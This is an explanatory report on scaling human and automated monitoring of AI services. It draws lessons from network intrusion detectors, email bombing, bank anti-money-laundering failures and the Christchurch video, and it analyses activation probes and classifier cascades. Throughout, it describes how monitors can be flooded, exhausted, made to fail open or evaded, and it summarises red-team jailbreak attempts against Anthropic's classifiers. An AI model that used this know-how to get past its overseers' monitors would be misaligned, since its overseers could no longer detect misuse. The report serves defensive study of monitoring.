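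In the full model, each kind of attack can set off alerts of different severity, and analysts differ in speed and skill. A linear program, a standard method for finding the best plan within fixed limits, chooses the average number of alerts of each kind to give each analyst. Some of these averages are impossible to carry out. If an alert takes 0.4 of a shift, the program may assign an analyst an average of 2.5 alerts per shift, but nobody can finish more than two. Schlenker and colleagues add limits until the averages match schedules that people can work.

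In simulated games with ten analysts and four types of alert, the defender's average score was −7.52 with the proposed policy, where a score closer to zero is better. The average was −9.09 when analysts read the highest-priority alerts first and −9.65 when alerts were assigned at random. The policy reduced losses by about 17% compared with the fixed priority order, which is a useful gain but not enough to make up for a team that is far too small.

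### Do randomised policies work outside small examples?

*A Game-Theoretic Approach for Alert Prioritization* (Laszka, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2017) applied game theory to alerts about the misuse of sensitive data such as medical records. Several of the same researchers then worked on *Get Your Workload in Order* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2018), which used data from Vanderbilt University Medical Center. On a workday, staff there opened records about 1.8 million times, and the system produced more than 30,000 alerts, far more than the privacy officers could check.

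One policy orders alert types at random, with calculated odds, and caps the time spent on each type so that one common type can't use up the whole budget. In a small invented example with four alert types and time for two reviews, the best policy put the most damaging type first 64% of the time and another type first the other 36%.

On the hospital data, checking alerts in a fixed order of potential damage did very poorly because employees could predict it. With the randomised policy, the simulated employees gave up on misuse entirely once the auditors could check 90 alerts a day, a little over a fifth of the daily average in the test. That result depends on penalties and gains that Yan and colleagues chose. They also assumed that each violation happens in one step and that violators calculate rationally, which the evidence on deterrence in the last section gives reason to doubt.

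An attack on a computer network may take place over several days, and the attacker can watch what the defender does. Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, therefore trained policies that respond to the current queue:

1. Give the attacker and the defender a simple policy each.
2. Find the best random mixture of the policies each side has so far.
3. Train a new policy for each side that does as well as possible against the other side's mixture.
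4. Add the new policies and repeat until they no longer bring much improvement.

A policy trained to choose which alerts to check was tested on simulated queues with an average of about 92,000 false alerts every half hour and a budget of around 1,000 checks. The trained policy did 50% better than dividing the checks evenly between alert types. The built-in priorities of Suricata, a widely used intrusion-detection tool, did worst. Overestimating or underestimating the attacker's resources made the trained policy only about 5% worse.

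In a second test, on credit-card fraud, two earlier game-theoretic methods sometimes did worse than simply dividing the budget evenly. Tong and colleagues think this is because those methods plan for one period at a time, while an attacker can adapt over several.

All these results come from simulations, and the calculations require the defender to know which alerts each kind of attack tends to set off. An AI provider may have seen too few real attacks to estimate that. It can get part of the benefit more simply by having people read mostly high-scoring alerts and a random sample of the rest, so that every alert has some chance of being read.

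### Has anyone deliberately flooded an AI provider's monitors?

The published figures for AI companies' own use of their agents don't show overloaded reviewers. As mentioned earlier, Anthropic's filters pass about 50 transcripts a week to people. Ellis (2026) reported in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* that OpenAI's internal monitor had examined tens of millions of coding sessions in five months. About 1,000 needed human review, which is also roughly 50 a week, and many of those came from deliberate tests.

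These queues are short because automated filters discard most alerts first. As the last section described, these filters can discard real alerts too. Wider coverage will also give the filters more alerts to process. Raising a sampling rate from 0.2% to 100% produces 500 times as many alerts from that traffic, unless the provider reduces its false-positive rate.

*From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed in research tests that an attacker can make language-model guardrails consume excessive computation. No source cited here describes a confirmed case of anyone deliberately flooding an AI provider's monitors or reviewers. The failures described in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* had more ordinary causes, such as a wrong setting, an agent running outside the logs and a very low sampling rate.

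The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a provider might mistake a flood for ordinary growth, or notice it and not disclose it.

Nobody has tested the prioritisation methods against a real flood of alerts. Most assume that false alerts come from ordinary users at a rate the defender already knows. Yan and colleagues defend this assumption for hospitals and banks, where an attacker would lose far more by manipulating the number of alerts than they would gain from a few undetected violations. That is plausible when the attacker is an employee with one account and a job to lose, but much less convincing for an AI service where anyone can open an account in minutes.

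## What happened in intrusion detection, email, banking and social media?

No AI provider has publicly confirmed a flood that overwhelmed its monitors, but people who run other kinds of monitoring have dealt with floods and shortages for decades. Engineers who protect computer networks have faced both deliberate overload and fast-growing traffic. Two large American banks did too little monitoring because they chose not to pay for more. In 2019, social media companies had to find and remove more than a million copies of one video within a day.

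### Detectors that fail open

In the 1990s, most commercial intrusion-detection systems copied passing packets and compared them with known attack patterns. Traffic never had to wait for these passive detectors, so an organisation could add one without slowing its network or changing any of its computers.

Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, compared passive intrusion detectors with firewalls, which all traffic has to pass through. A good firewall fails closed, so if it crashes, the network is cut off but safe. A passive detector can't do this, so if it crashes or runs out of memory, traffic continues unchecked. Ptacek and Newsham tested four of the most popular detectors and found all four vulnerable to every class of attack they studied, including resource exhaustion.

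They thought crashes were the easier problem, because a developer can fix a bug once somebody finds it. Shortages were harder to prevent because a detector can run out of resources at many points.

Offline monitoring of an AI service is passive in the same way, so users would not notice if it stopped for an hour. A provider can avoid this by letting the monitor block traffic, but Ptacek and Newsham warned that an attacker could trick such a system into blocking legitimate users.

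### Bro, a detector designed to be attacked

Vern Paxson, a researcher at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, was working on a detector called Bro at about the same time. In his paper *Bro*, he assumed that attackers would eventually know all its techniques, have its source code, and try to overwhelm it. To ignore this, he wrote, would be "to build a house of cards".

Because of this assumption, Paxson required that Bro not drop packets, even at the full speed of the laboratory's internet link. A detector that can't keep up with its network's traffic drops some packets unread. An attacker can cause a peak in traffic, so operators who accept these losses can't count on peaks and break-ins rarely coinciding.

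He met the requirement partly by having Bro do very little work on most packets. For many connections, Bro captured only the packets that open and close them, often about four. These were enough to show which computers had communicated, for how long, and how much data they had exchanged. Bro captured every packet only for the few applications it could analyse in detail.

*Overload attacks* (Paxson, 1997), part of an earlier version of the paper, describes what an operator can do if the traffic still becomes too heavy. The operator can shed load, for example by ignoring web traffic for a while, but an attacker who knows which traffic the detector ignores can exploit this. The operator can also keep the detector's capacity and usual load private, so that an attacker can't be sure of having overwhelmed it. Bro also regularly reported how many packets it had received and lost, so its operators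 could tell when it was falling behind.

Bro also had a defence against complete failure. If it spent too long on one packet, a timer shut it down and logged the shutdown, and a simpler program started recording the raw traffic. Nobody would get an immediate warning of a break-in during that time, but the evidence could be examined later. There was still a short gap before recording began, which Paxson suggested closing with a second machine that recorded all the time.

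AI providers can copy this last defence almost directly by saving an exchange when a real-time check fails and checking it when capacity returns. But the system that saves exchanges has to keep working when the check fails or is turned off. As described earlier, the setting that turned off Anthropic's blocking classifiers for some traffic also turned off the record of what they would have flagged.

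### When ordinary traffic crashed Bro

Bro's precautions against attackers caused a different problem on larger networks. In *Operational Experiences with High-Volume Network Intrusion Detection*, Dreger, Feldmann, Paxson et al. (2004) ran Bro on a Munich network that served two universities and about 50,000 computers.

An intrusion detector has to keep a record of each open connection, because the next packet might complete an attack. Bro, one such system, kept most connections in memory until it detected that they had closed. Paxson, its designer, had avoided a time limit because an attacker could wait for it to pass. But many connections never visibly close. On a six-day recording of the network's traffic, Bro filled its gigabyte of memory with connections and crashed after two and a half days. The number of new connections had not been rising, so a surge in traffic did not cause the crash.

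Dreger and colleagues made several changes:

- **Inactivity timeouts.** Bro now forgot a connection after a period of silence, 30 minutes in the main test. Its memory use then followed the traffic up and down instead of growing steadily.
- **Smaller records.** More than a fifth of connection attempts never received a reply. Bro had used at least 240 bytes for each of them. The new version used 36 bytes until both computers had sent something, which cut the memory needed for connections by 51% on one recording and 36% on another.
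- **Load levels.** Traffic in the early afternoon was about four times as heavy as at night. A fixed setup would either waste capacity at night or lose packets during the day, so Bro switched between prepared configurations as the load changed. At night it could analyse all web traffic in detail.

After this work, Bro still dropped packets two or three times an hour, which Dreger and colleagues accepted. They concluded that network detection involves an unusual trade-off. Programmers can often save computing time by using more memory, or the reverse. A detector that stores less information usually uses less of both, but it catches fewer attacks.

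AI monitoring involves a similar choice when harm builds up over many exchanges, because a provider has to decide how long to keep an account's history. A 30-day limit on logs works much like Bro's timeout. It keeps storage costs down, but nobody can later connect two halves of an attack if they happened two months apart. Dreger and colleagues let each operator choose the timeouts so that an attacker couldn't find them in the public source code. Such secrecy helps, but it doesn't increase the monitor's capacity.

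### Repairing the worst case

A detector can also fall behind because a single item takes far longer than average to process. Dreger and colleagues found that this could happen without an attack. The detector Bro occasionally had to enlarge its connection table, which took hundreds of milliseconds and caused it to lose packets. They changed the program to move entries to the larger table a few at a time.

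Smith, Estan and Jha (2006), in *Backtracking Algorithmic Complexity Attacks Against a NIDS*, studied a deliberate version of the problem in Snort, a popular open-source detector. A Snort rule is a list of conditions, for example that one phrase must follow another. If a later condition failed, Snort went back and tried every other place where the earlier conditions held. Traffic built to exploit this could slow inspection by a factor of up to 1.5 million. In the worst live tests, Snort missed all 300 intrusions the researchers sent.

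Most of this work was repetition, which the repair avoided. Whether the remaining conditions hold depends only on the packet and the position where the search starts. The revised program therefore uses memoization, keeping a table of the conditions it has already tried and where it tried them. If it reaches the same combination again, the attempt will fail, so the program skips it.

For a packet of *n* bytes and a rule with *k* conditions that can each match in many places, the most work an attacker can force changes roughly as follows:

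before: *n*^*k*, after: *k* × *n*²

With 1,000 bytes and four conditions, this reduces the number of steps from a trillion to four million. In practice, the repaired Snort took less than ten times as long on the attack traffic as on average traffic, and it detected all 300 intrusions. The table increased Snort's memory use by less than 0.1%.

Smith and colleagues preferred memoization to two earlier proposals, which were to abandon a check that takes too long or to restart the detector. Both proposals keep the system running but leave gaps in detection. Memoization speeds Snort up without changing its results. Snort's developers adopted it, and the public vulnerability record, GCVE's *CVE-2006-6931* (2007), lists only versions before 2.6.1 as affected.

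How much of this applies to AI depends on the monitor. The computation an ordinary classifier uses depends mainly on the number of tokens it reads, so a provider can calculate the worst case in advance. A monitor that reasons before answering is less predictable, and researchers have shown that attackers can make such guardrails use excessive computation. A chain of reasoning has no obvious equivalent of Snort's table. The provider can cap its length, but may then get the empty replies that Leong found. The provider should at least measure its slowest checks as well as the average, since a good average would have completely hidden Snort's problem.

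Current detectors give operators more control over what happens when resources run out. Suricata, another open-source system, can run passively or directly in the path of the traffic. According to Suricata's *Exception Policies*, when it runs in the path it fails closed by default for most faults, including running out of its allotted memory, dropping the whole connection if it can and otherwise the packet. In passive mode it ignores these faults by default. When Suricata applies a policy that an operator has set, it notes this in the connection's record and counts such cases.

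Suricata's developers can also simulate a lost packet or a full memory to see how the system behaves. An AI provider could similarly make a check time out on purpose. Such tests would have exposed several of the surprising defaults described earlier, before an overload did.

### Emails that bury a warning

Email systems have limits on message size and people's attention. Some spam filters skip messages above a certain size, because scanning them is slow and spam has mostly been short. This saves a lot of computation and misses little spam as long as large spam stays rare, but it is the same choice as skipping the check on an oversized prompt. The padding described earlier is a separate problem, because it affects messages that the filter does scan.

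A filter also has difficulty with a flood of individually legitimate messages. In email bombing, an attacker gets a huge number of them sent to an address, such as subscription confirmations from real websites. According to TechTarget, an alert from HC3, the US health department's cybersecurity centre, described a 2016 attack that made thousands of government inboxes unusable for days.

Criminals also use such floods to hide fraud. The University of Aberdeen's *Email Bombs* reports a police warning about fraud against students and other young people in north-east Scotland. The criminals used victims' Microsoft accounts to buy games consoles, then flooded their email to confuse them and delay their noticing the purchases. If a victim receives 5,000 messages and needs five seconds to look at each, finding an order confirmation could take almost seven hours, and the console may have shipped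 by then.

In such a case, the email service has delivered the warning, but the recipient has limited time to read, and the attacker knows roughly how much.

HC3 recommended confirmed opt-in and tests such as reCAPTCHA to organisations. With confirmed opt-in, a website sends one message asking whether the person wants to subscribe, and sends nothing more without a reply. A test such as reCAPTCHA makes it harder for software to submit the sign-up form. Researchers have also proposed proof-of-work, which requires a sender's computer to do a small calculation for each message. All these measures depend on websites or senders, so a victim can't put them in place alone. Even with confirmed opt-in, 5,000 sites can still send a victim 5,000 messages.

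An AI provider is in a better position because it controls both the classifiers that produce alerts and the queue that receives them. It can merge repeated alerts about one account before they reach a reviewer. It can also give the most serious harms their own queue and reviewers, so that thousands of alerts about advertising spam can't hold up one about a biological weapon. A flood of false alerts about biological weapons would still be a problem.

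### US Bank set its alerts by the size of its staff

The Bank Secrecy Act requires American banks to look for signs of money laundering and report them. The process closely resembles monitoring at an AI service. Software flags transactions, employees investigate the alerts, and the bank reports suspicious transactions to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes agency.

According to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2018), from April 2004 US Bank set its software to generate a fixed number of certain alerts each month, instead of one for every transaction above a given level of risk. The U.S. Department of Justice found bank documents from as early as 2005 acknowledging that staffing levels determined these limits. In December 2009, the officer in charge of preventing money laundering warned that the staff were "stretched dangerously thin".

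If a bank fixes its number of alerts, the risk score needed to trigger one rises as business grows. Suppose the bank allows 1,000 alerts a month, and exactly 1,000 transactions score above 80. If the number of transactions doubles, about 2,000 will score above 80, but the bank will still get only 1,000 alerts. It will then miss about half of the transactions it would once have investigated, even though nobody has changed a setting.

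Below-threshold testing gave US Bank a good way to measure what it was missing. Investigators take some transactions that fell short of an alert and examine them as if the software had flagged them. If the alert limit is set well, they should find little. Suppose 1,000 transactions fall just below the limit, and investigators examine a random 50 and find that 20 are suspicious. The bank is then probably missing about 400 suspicious transactions in that group, and plausibly anywhere from 260 to 540.

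In US Bank's own tests, between 25% and 80% of the transactions examined were linked to suspicious activity, according to the trade publication Corporate Compliance Insights. "Suspicious" means worth reporting, not proven to be criminal, but even 25% suggests that the limit was far too strict. FinCEN (2018) found that the bank kept the limits and ended the tests.

The penalties totaled $613 million. FinCEN's director said that the bank's own staff had warned against the limits and that management had ignored the warnings. Prosecutors also said the bank had to report on its staffing, explain why that staffing was sufficient, and identify any independent tests of how it generated and investigated alerts.

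Taking staffing into account is reasonable in itself, because a team can read only so many alerts a day. US Bank's mistake was to keep its limit on alerts after its tests had shown that the limit left suspicious activity undetected, and then to stop testing.

An AI provider can run the same kind of test on exchanges that score just below its classifier's threshold, but it will need larger samples because harmful exchanges are so rare. If one in 1,000 of these exchanges is harmful, reviewers would have to read about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. A stronger model could read the sample first.

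### TD Bank left out whole types of transaction

TD Bank's American business had an even larger gap. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, it left 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, unmonitored from January 2018 to April 2024. The bank had excluded most cheques and all domestic transfers through the automated clearing house, the network that US banks use for payments such as wages.

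The IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* describes a monitoring programme that hardly changed from 2014 to 2022, even though the bank's products and risks changed. The bank postponed and cancelled improvements to stay within a "flat cost paradigm". Between 2019 and 2023, three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts, and five employees helped one of the networks.

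If the 8% of transactions that TD Bank monitored had been chosen at random, the bank would have had a 98% chance of examining at least one of 50 transfers made by a network. Instead, the bank excluded whole types of payment, so automated monitoring would have examined nothing from a network that used only those types, however many transfers it made. This is an extreme case of the problem described earlier, in which sampling rates differ between kinds of AI traffic.

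In 2024 the bank pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $1.8 billion, improve its controls, and accept an independent monitor. The money that the three networks moved equaled less than 0.004% of the unmonitored activity, though prosecutors may not have found all the laundering. Because known laundering was so rare, checks on almost every transaction would have found nothing, which helps explain why monitoring looked like an easy place to save money.

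Managers at US Bank and TD Bank created the shortage when they decided how much monitoring to pay for. No adversary flooded either bank with transactions to exhaust its checks, but criminals could still benefit from the shortage.

### Why more reports can contain less information

Large fines can lead banks to report too many transactions. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) models a bank that monitors transactions and a government agency that uses the bank's reports to choose what to investigate. The government fines the bank if it fails to report money laundering. If the fine is too high, the bank protects itself by reporting transactions that it barely suspects, and the agency can no longer tell which reports matter.

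A simplified version shows how this happens. Suppose a report costs the bank *c*, the fine for an unreported case of laundering is *F*, and the government eventually discovers every such case. If the bank thinks a transaction has probability *x* of being laundering, it expects to lose *x* × *F* by staying silent. It therefore files a report whenever:

*x* > *c*/*F*

Suppose each report costs $500. The bank has 100 transactions that each have a 20% chance of being money laundering, 1,000 with a 2% chance, and 10,000 with a 0.2% chance, so each group contains 20 laundering cases on average. The agency has time to investigate 100 reports and picks them at random.

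| Fine | Bank reports if the chance is above | Reports | Real cases reported | Real cases the agency finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 5% | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| $50,000 | 1% | 1,100 | 40 | 3.6 |
| $500,000 | 0.1% | 11,100 | 60 | 0.5 |

The highest fine triples the number of real cases that the bank reports, but the agency finds almost none. In this version, a lower fine or a charge for each report would raise the threshold again.

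The result holds only if the agency cannot tell strong reports from weak ones. If the bank stated its honest estimate on each report, the agency could check the 100 most suspicious first and find 20 real cases at any of these fines. But a bank that fears punishment may be reluctant to write that a transaction is probably innocent.

Evidence from real banks is mixed. Unger and van Waarden (2009), in *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data*, found that the number of reports rose while the quality of the information fell in most countries, but not in the Netherlands. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, compared Italian banks before and after inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially when the authorities followed up with an intervention, and the increase was not limited to low-quality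 reports. This suggests that pressure on a bank can improve its monitoring as well as its self-protection, though it doesn't refute Takáts, because inspections are not the same as fines.

Something similar can happen inside an AI company. If managers blame the team that builds a classifier for every missed case, but a separate review team has to handle the false alarms, the builders have a reason to make the classifier flag almost everything. Its recall will look excellent while the reviewers find fewer and fewer harmful exchanges. The company can counter this by judging the builders on how many harmful exchanges the reviewers find.

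### The Christchurch video

On 15 March 2019, a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the killings live on Facebook. According to Facebook figures quoted by Just Security, fewer than 200 people watched live, and nobody reported the video until 12 minutes after it ended. It had about 4,000 views before Facebook removed it.

The copies were a much larger problem. According to Facebook's *Update on New Zealand* (2019), the company removed about 1.5 million videos of the attack in the first 24 hours, an average of 17 a second. It blocked more than 1.2 million of these at upload, before anyone saw them on the site.

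Facebook could do this because it had made a digital fingerprint of the original, which let software recognise visually similar copies. Some versions, such as screen recordings, were harder to match, so the company added a system that compared the sound. The 1.2 million blocked uploads were about 80% of the videos it removed. The figures leave out any copies it never found, so 80% isn't the share of all copies that it blocked.

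Engadget's *A New Zealand shooting video hit YouTube every second this weekend* (2019) describes how YouTube responded when copies of a shooting video were uploaded as often as once a second. Normally, its software flagged suspect videos and a human moderator decided whether to remove them. During the surge, YouTube let the software remove videos itself. It also disabled some search functions, including sorting by upload date, which made new copies harder to find.

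YouTube may have had difficulties besides the number of moderators. If a review took one minute, 60 people working at the same time could have kept up with one video a second, and Tubefilter (2019) reported that YouTube had thousands of moderators. But the software also flagged videos that weren't copies, and YouTube didn't publish how many. Delay mattered too, because viewers could save and repost a video while it waited for review.

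Neal Mohan, YouTube's chief product officer, acknowledged that the decision also led the software to delete harmless videos, and YouTube was still finding copies of the attack video three days later. Human-rights groups already had reason to worry about automated removal. The Syrian Archive, which preserves evidence of abuses in Syria, had reported losing more than 100,000 videos from YouTube, according to Just Security. Those losses didn't result from the Christchurch decision, but they show that mistaken removals can destroy evidence when no person checks first.

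An AI provider whose reviewers were overwhelmed might do the same and act on every alert automatically. Whether that is reasonable depends heavily on how common harmful exchanges are. On the imaginary service, where one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, fewer than 1% of alerts are real. If one in 100 were harmful, as might happen when many people copy the same attack, 90% of the same check's alerts would be real, and automatic blocking would make far fewer mistakes for each harmful exchange it stopped. In a flood of false alerts, almost every automatic action would hit an innocent user.

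The provider should also prefer actions it can reverse. A user can retry a blocked request an hour later, but may lose months of work if the provider closes their account.

Fingerprints work only on copies, so somebody has to identify the first example. In an NPR interview republished by KETR (2019), Mohan said that a new event has "no reference file". Similarly, once an AI provider has found a harmful prompt that people are sharing, it can search for copies and close variants, but that won't help with the first person to use it.

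### Who set the limits, and what restored coverage?

| Case | Who or what set the limit | Did adversaries know of it? | What restored coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snort | An inefficient way of matching rules | Researchers found it and told the developers | Storing earlier results |
| Bro in Munich | The memory of the machine | The design was public, but ordinary traffic caused the crash | Timeouts, smaller records and load levels |
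| Email floods | The time a person has to read | Yes | Stricter sign-up on websites, which helps only partly |
| US Bank | Managers, according to staff numbers | No sign that they did | Penalties and a duty to report on staffing and tests |
| TD Bank | Managers, to hold down costs | Unclear, though employees helped one network | A guilty plea, required improvements and an independent monitor |
| Christchurch | The speed of human review and the lack of an earlier copy to match | Some uploaders altered their copies to avoid detection | Fingerprints, sound matching and removal without review |

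Only Snort regained full coverage with almost no trade-off, because its limit came from unnecessary work. Bro's operators had to give up some detection, and YouTube gave up some accuracy. An AI provider should therefore look for repeated computation before it lowers a sampling rate or switches to a weaker monitor.

At least two of the six failures, Bro's crash and US Bank's missed reports, did not require an adversary who knew about the limit. A provider that waits for signs of an attack before adding capacity would have missed both. Relying on someone inside the company to speak up would also be unwise. US Bank acknowledged the problem in its documents in 2005 and one of its officers warned about it in 2009, but the penalties came only in 2018.

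## Can cheap checks cover all traffic?

A language model has to process every token of a request to answer it. A separate monitor that reads the same text repeats some of this work, as Snort did before the repair. A provider can avoid much of the repetition by reusing what the main model has already computed. It can save more compute by running a compute-intensive monitor only where a lighter one flags something suspicious. With both methods, it may be able to check all traffic.

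### How a cascade spreads the cost

A cascade runs a cheap check on everything and a costlier check on whatever the cheap one flags. If the cheap check costs *c*₁, the costly one costs *c*₂, and a share *e* of traffic goes on to the costly one:

average cost = *c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂

Suppose a simple check runs on every exchange and uses 1 unit of the monitoring budget each time, while a more intensive check uses 50. If the simple check sends 5% of exchanges to the intensive one, the average is 3.5 units per exchange, compared with 50 if every exchange got the intensive check. If it sends 30%, the average rises to 16.

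The share of exchanges sent on to the costly check can jump within hours. The imaginary service handles about 116 exchanges a second, so the costly check receives about 6 a second if 5% are sent on, and 35 a second if 30% are. Such a jump can happen without an adversary. If the cheap check looks for cybersecurity questions, news of a serious software flaw could lead thousands of programmers to ask about it on the same afternoon. A provider with capacity for only 6 a second would then have to fail open or fail closed on the rest. To avoid this, it needs spare capacity in the costly check or a rule for surges, such as acting on the cheap check's score alone until traffic falls.

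A cascade can also lose recall, because it catches a harmful exchange only if both checks flag it. If two checks each have 95% recall and their errors are independent, together they catch about 90% of harmful exchanges (0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90).

The provider can avoid most of this loss by letting the cheap check flag more exchanges. A false alarm at that stage uses some extra computation but doesn't block anyone's request. With the bell curves from the earlier example about splitting inputs, the check catches 82% of harmful exchanges when it flags 0.1% of harmless ones, and 99% when it flags 5% of harmless ones. A classifier too weak to block requests by itself can therefore work well as the first stage of a cascade.

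How much a cascade saves depends on the cost of its first check, which runs on all traffic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues first built a cascade from two separate classifiers, the smaller costing about a third as much as the larger. Only about 10% of traffic went on to the larger one, so the smaller one accounted for 77% of the total cost. The cascade was 5.4 times cheaper than their previous single classifier, but an updated version of the larger classifier was already three times cheaper by itself, so the cascade and the other changes contributed less than a factor of two. To save much more, a provider needs a first check that costs almost nothing to run on all traffic.

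### What an activation probe reads

As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which later layers use. Activations often contain information about what the text means, including whether it concerns something dangerous. An activation probe is a small classifier that turns them into a score. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

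score = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*)

Here *x* is the list of activations, *w* is the list of weights, and *b* is a constant. The function σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1.

To train a probe, a developer collects exchanges labelled harmful or harmless, runs the main model on them, and adjusts the probe's weights, but not the main model's, until harmful exchanges score high and harmless ones score low.

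Each label covers a whole exchange, which causes a problem if the provider wants a score at every token. An exchange labelled harmful may start with 300 harmless tokens, and ordinary training would teach the probe to treat such openings as suspicious. To prevent this, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues averaged the score over 16 tokens at a time, so that one odd token couldn't set off an alarm, and gave most weight in training to the points where the probe was most confident of harm. With this weighting, training barely penalises a low score on the harmless opening of a harmful exchange but heavily penalises a confident alarm in a harmless one. The probe missed the fewest attacks when they used both changes.

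Probes need little compute because they reuse activations that the main model has already computed. For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 calculations per token. Even a fairly small separate classifier, with 4 billion parameters, needs about 8 billion calculations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Building a probe requires access to the model's internals, and a provider has to train a new one for each new model, because the activations differ.

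### Anthropic's study of cheap monitors

Using Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% overhead, the figure mentioned earlier. It comes from a 2025 study in which Cunningham, Peng and colleagues looked for cheaper ways to detect requests about biological weapons.

One of their alternatives was to retrain a copy of the main model's last layer as a classifier. The earlier layers run once, and their output goes to both the original last layer, which produces the reply, and the retrained copy, which classifies the prompt. Because the original layer is unchanged, the classifier can't make the replies worse.

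| Check on the prompt | Extra computation | Result in the test |
|---|---|---|
| One retrained layer | about 4% | Slightly better than a separate classifier costing 25% |
| Probe using a moving average | about 0.1% | Between separate classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe using a plain average | about 0.1% | Worse than a separate classifier costing 0.6% |

The table uses illustrative costs because the real ones would reveal confidential details of Anthropic's models. Retraining more layers, up to 16, brought no clear improvement.

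The plain average did badly partly because long inputs dilute a harmful passage. The moving average gives half the weight to the newest token and half to everything before it, and the prompt's score is the highest value this average reaches. A short harmful passage can therefore raise the score even in a long prompt.

Putting either the moving-average probe or the retrained layer at the front of a cascade cut compute use more than tenfold without significantly reducing performance. Some cascades did slightly better than the most compute-intensive classifier alone. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues think this was because the first check screened out harmless prompts that the more intensive one would have flagged by mistake.

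They also warned that nobody had yet attacked these checks directly. The test included about 2,500 prompts from people trying to break a classifier, but they were attacking a different system. An adversary who could get the cheap check to score a harmful prompt as harmless with high confidence would keep that prompt from reaching the stronger check.

### How well the cascade worked on real traffic

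The system that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues published in January 2026 combines these ideas. A linear probe scores every exchange while the model writes its reply. If the score passes a threshold, a separate classifier, built from Claude Haiku 4.5, also scores the exchange. The decision then rests on both:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Anthropic ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025, in a trial alongside the live service. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. People paid to attack the system then spent about 1,736 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about weapons of mass destruction. They took 30 hours to find one high-risk flaw, defined as an attack that answers more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.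 Nobody found an attack that worked on all eight.

| System | Computing cost | Production traffic refused | High-risk flaws | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 28 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

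The clearest result is the reduction in computation. The paper's headline figure, a fortyfold reduction, compares the last system with the one in the table that uses the most computation. Compared with the oldest system, the reduction is about 29-fold. Anthropic reported an overhead of about 23% for the original version of the oldest system, so the last one probably adds less than 1% to the computation needed to run the main model.

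The 0.38% refusal rate quoted earlier makes the improvement look larger than it is, because it comes from the original published system. The version rebuilt for this comparison had a refusal rate of only 0.073%. The final system refused slightly more often than the two before it.

The difference in flaws could also be partly luck. If every attempt had the same small chance of success, a system as weak as the oldest would produce no more than one flaw in 198,000 attempts about 12% of the time, and a system no stronger than the plain cascade would do so about half the time. Anthropic also changed some of the questions and rewards partway through the series. The results are therefore good evidence that the probe greatly reduced the compute needed for checking without making it weaker, but only modest evidence that it made checking stronger.

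### Probes for million-token prompts

Inputs in the main offline tests of Anthropic's probe were at most 20,000 tokens long. Google DeepMind tested probes on much longer inputs in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). These probes were trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers built long harmless prompts, averaging more than 900,000 tokens, by combining short requests with public program code, and they built long harmful prompts in a similar way.

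| Check | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, plain average | 99% | 0.5% |
| Probe, average weighted by learned attention | 88% | 0% |
| Probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 14% |
| Probe, highest ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention-weighted probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a monitor | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Averaging a probe's scores across all the tokens in a prompt dilutes the high ones, so the probe misses almost every long attack. Using the highest score instead solves that problem but causes many more false alarms, as splitting an input does. One probe that relied on single high-scoring tokens caught all of the long attacks but also flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

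Kramár and colleagues therefore chose a compromise for their main experiments. Their probe calculates a weighted average for every run of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest. A short harmful passage can still stand out, but a single odd token matters less. They trained it only on short prompts. Training on long prompts also worked but cost 22 times as much, mostly because the activations for a million tokens take up so much memory.

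Google's cascade also differs from Anthropic's in what it sends to the second check. It lets a prompt through if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, flags it if the score is above an upper one, and sends only the prompts in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a flood of blatantly harmful requests, this rule would reserve the compute-heavy Gemini check for doubtful cases, but nothing corrects the probe's most confident mistakes.

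Sending 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone, and a cheaper setting still beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. These error rates count a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, and the uncertainty is wide enough that the exact ranking may be wrong. Google has since put probes based on this work into public versions of Gemini.

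### What Anthropic runs now

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes a cascade of the same kind for cybersecurity. A probe screens all traffic and passes on anything it flags as related to cybersecurity. A separate language model, trained as a classifier, then assesses the conversation, and its verdict and the probe's together determine whether the conversation is blocked. Anthropic weighted the training examples towards long agent tasks because it considers these the main route to widespread abuse.

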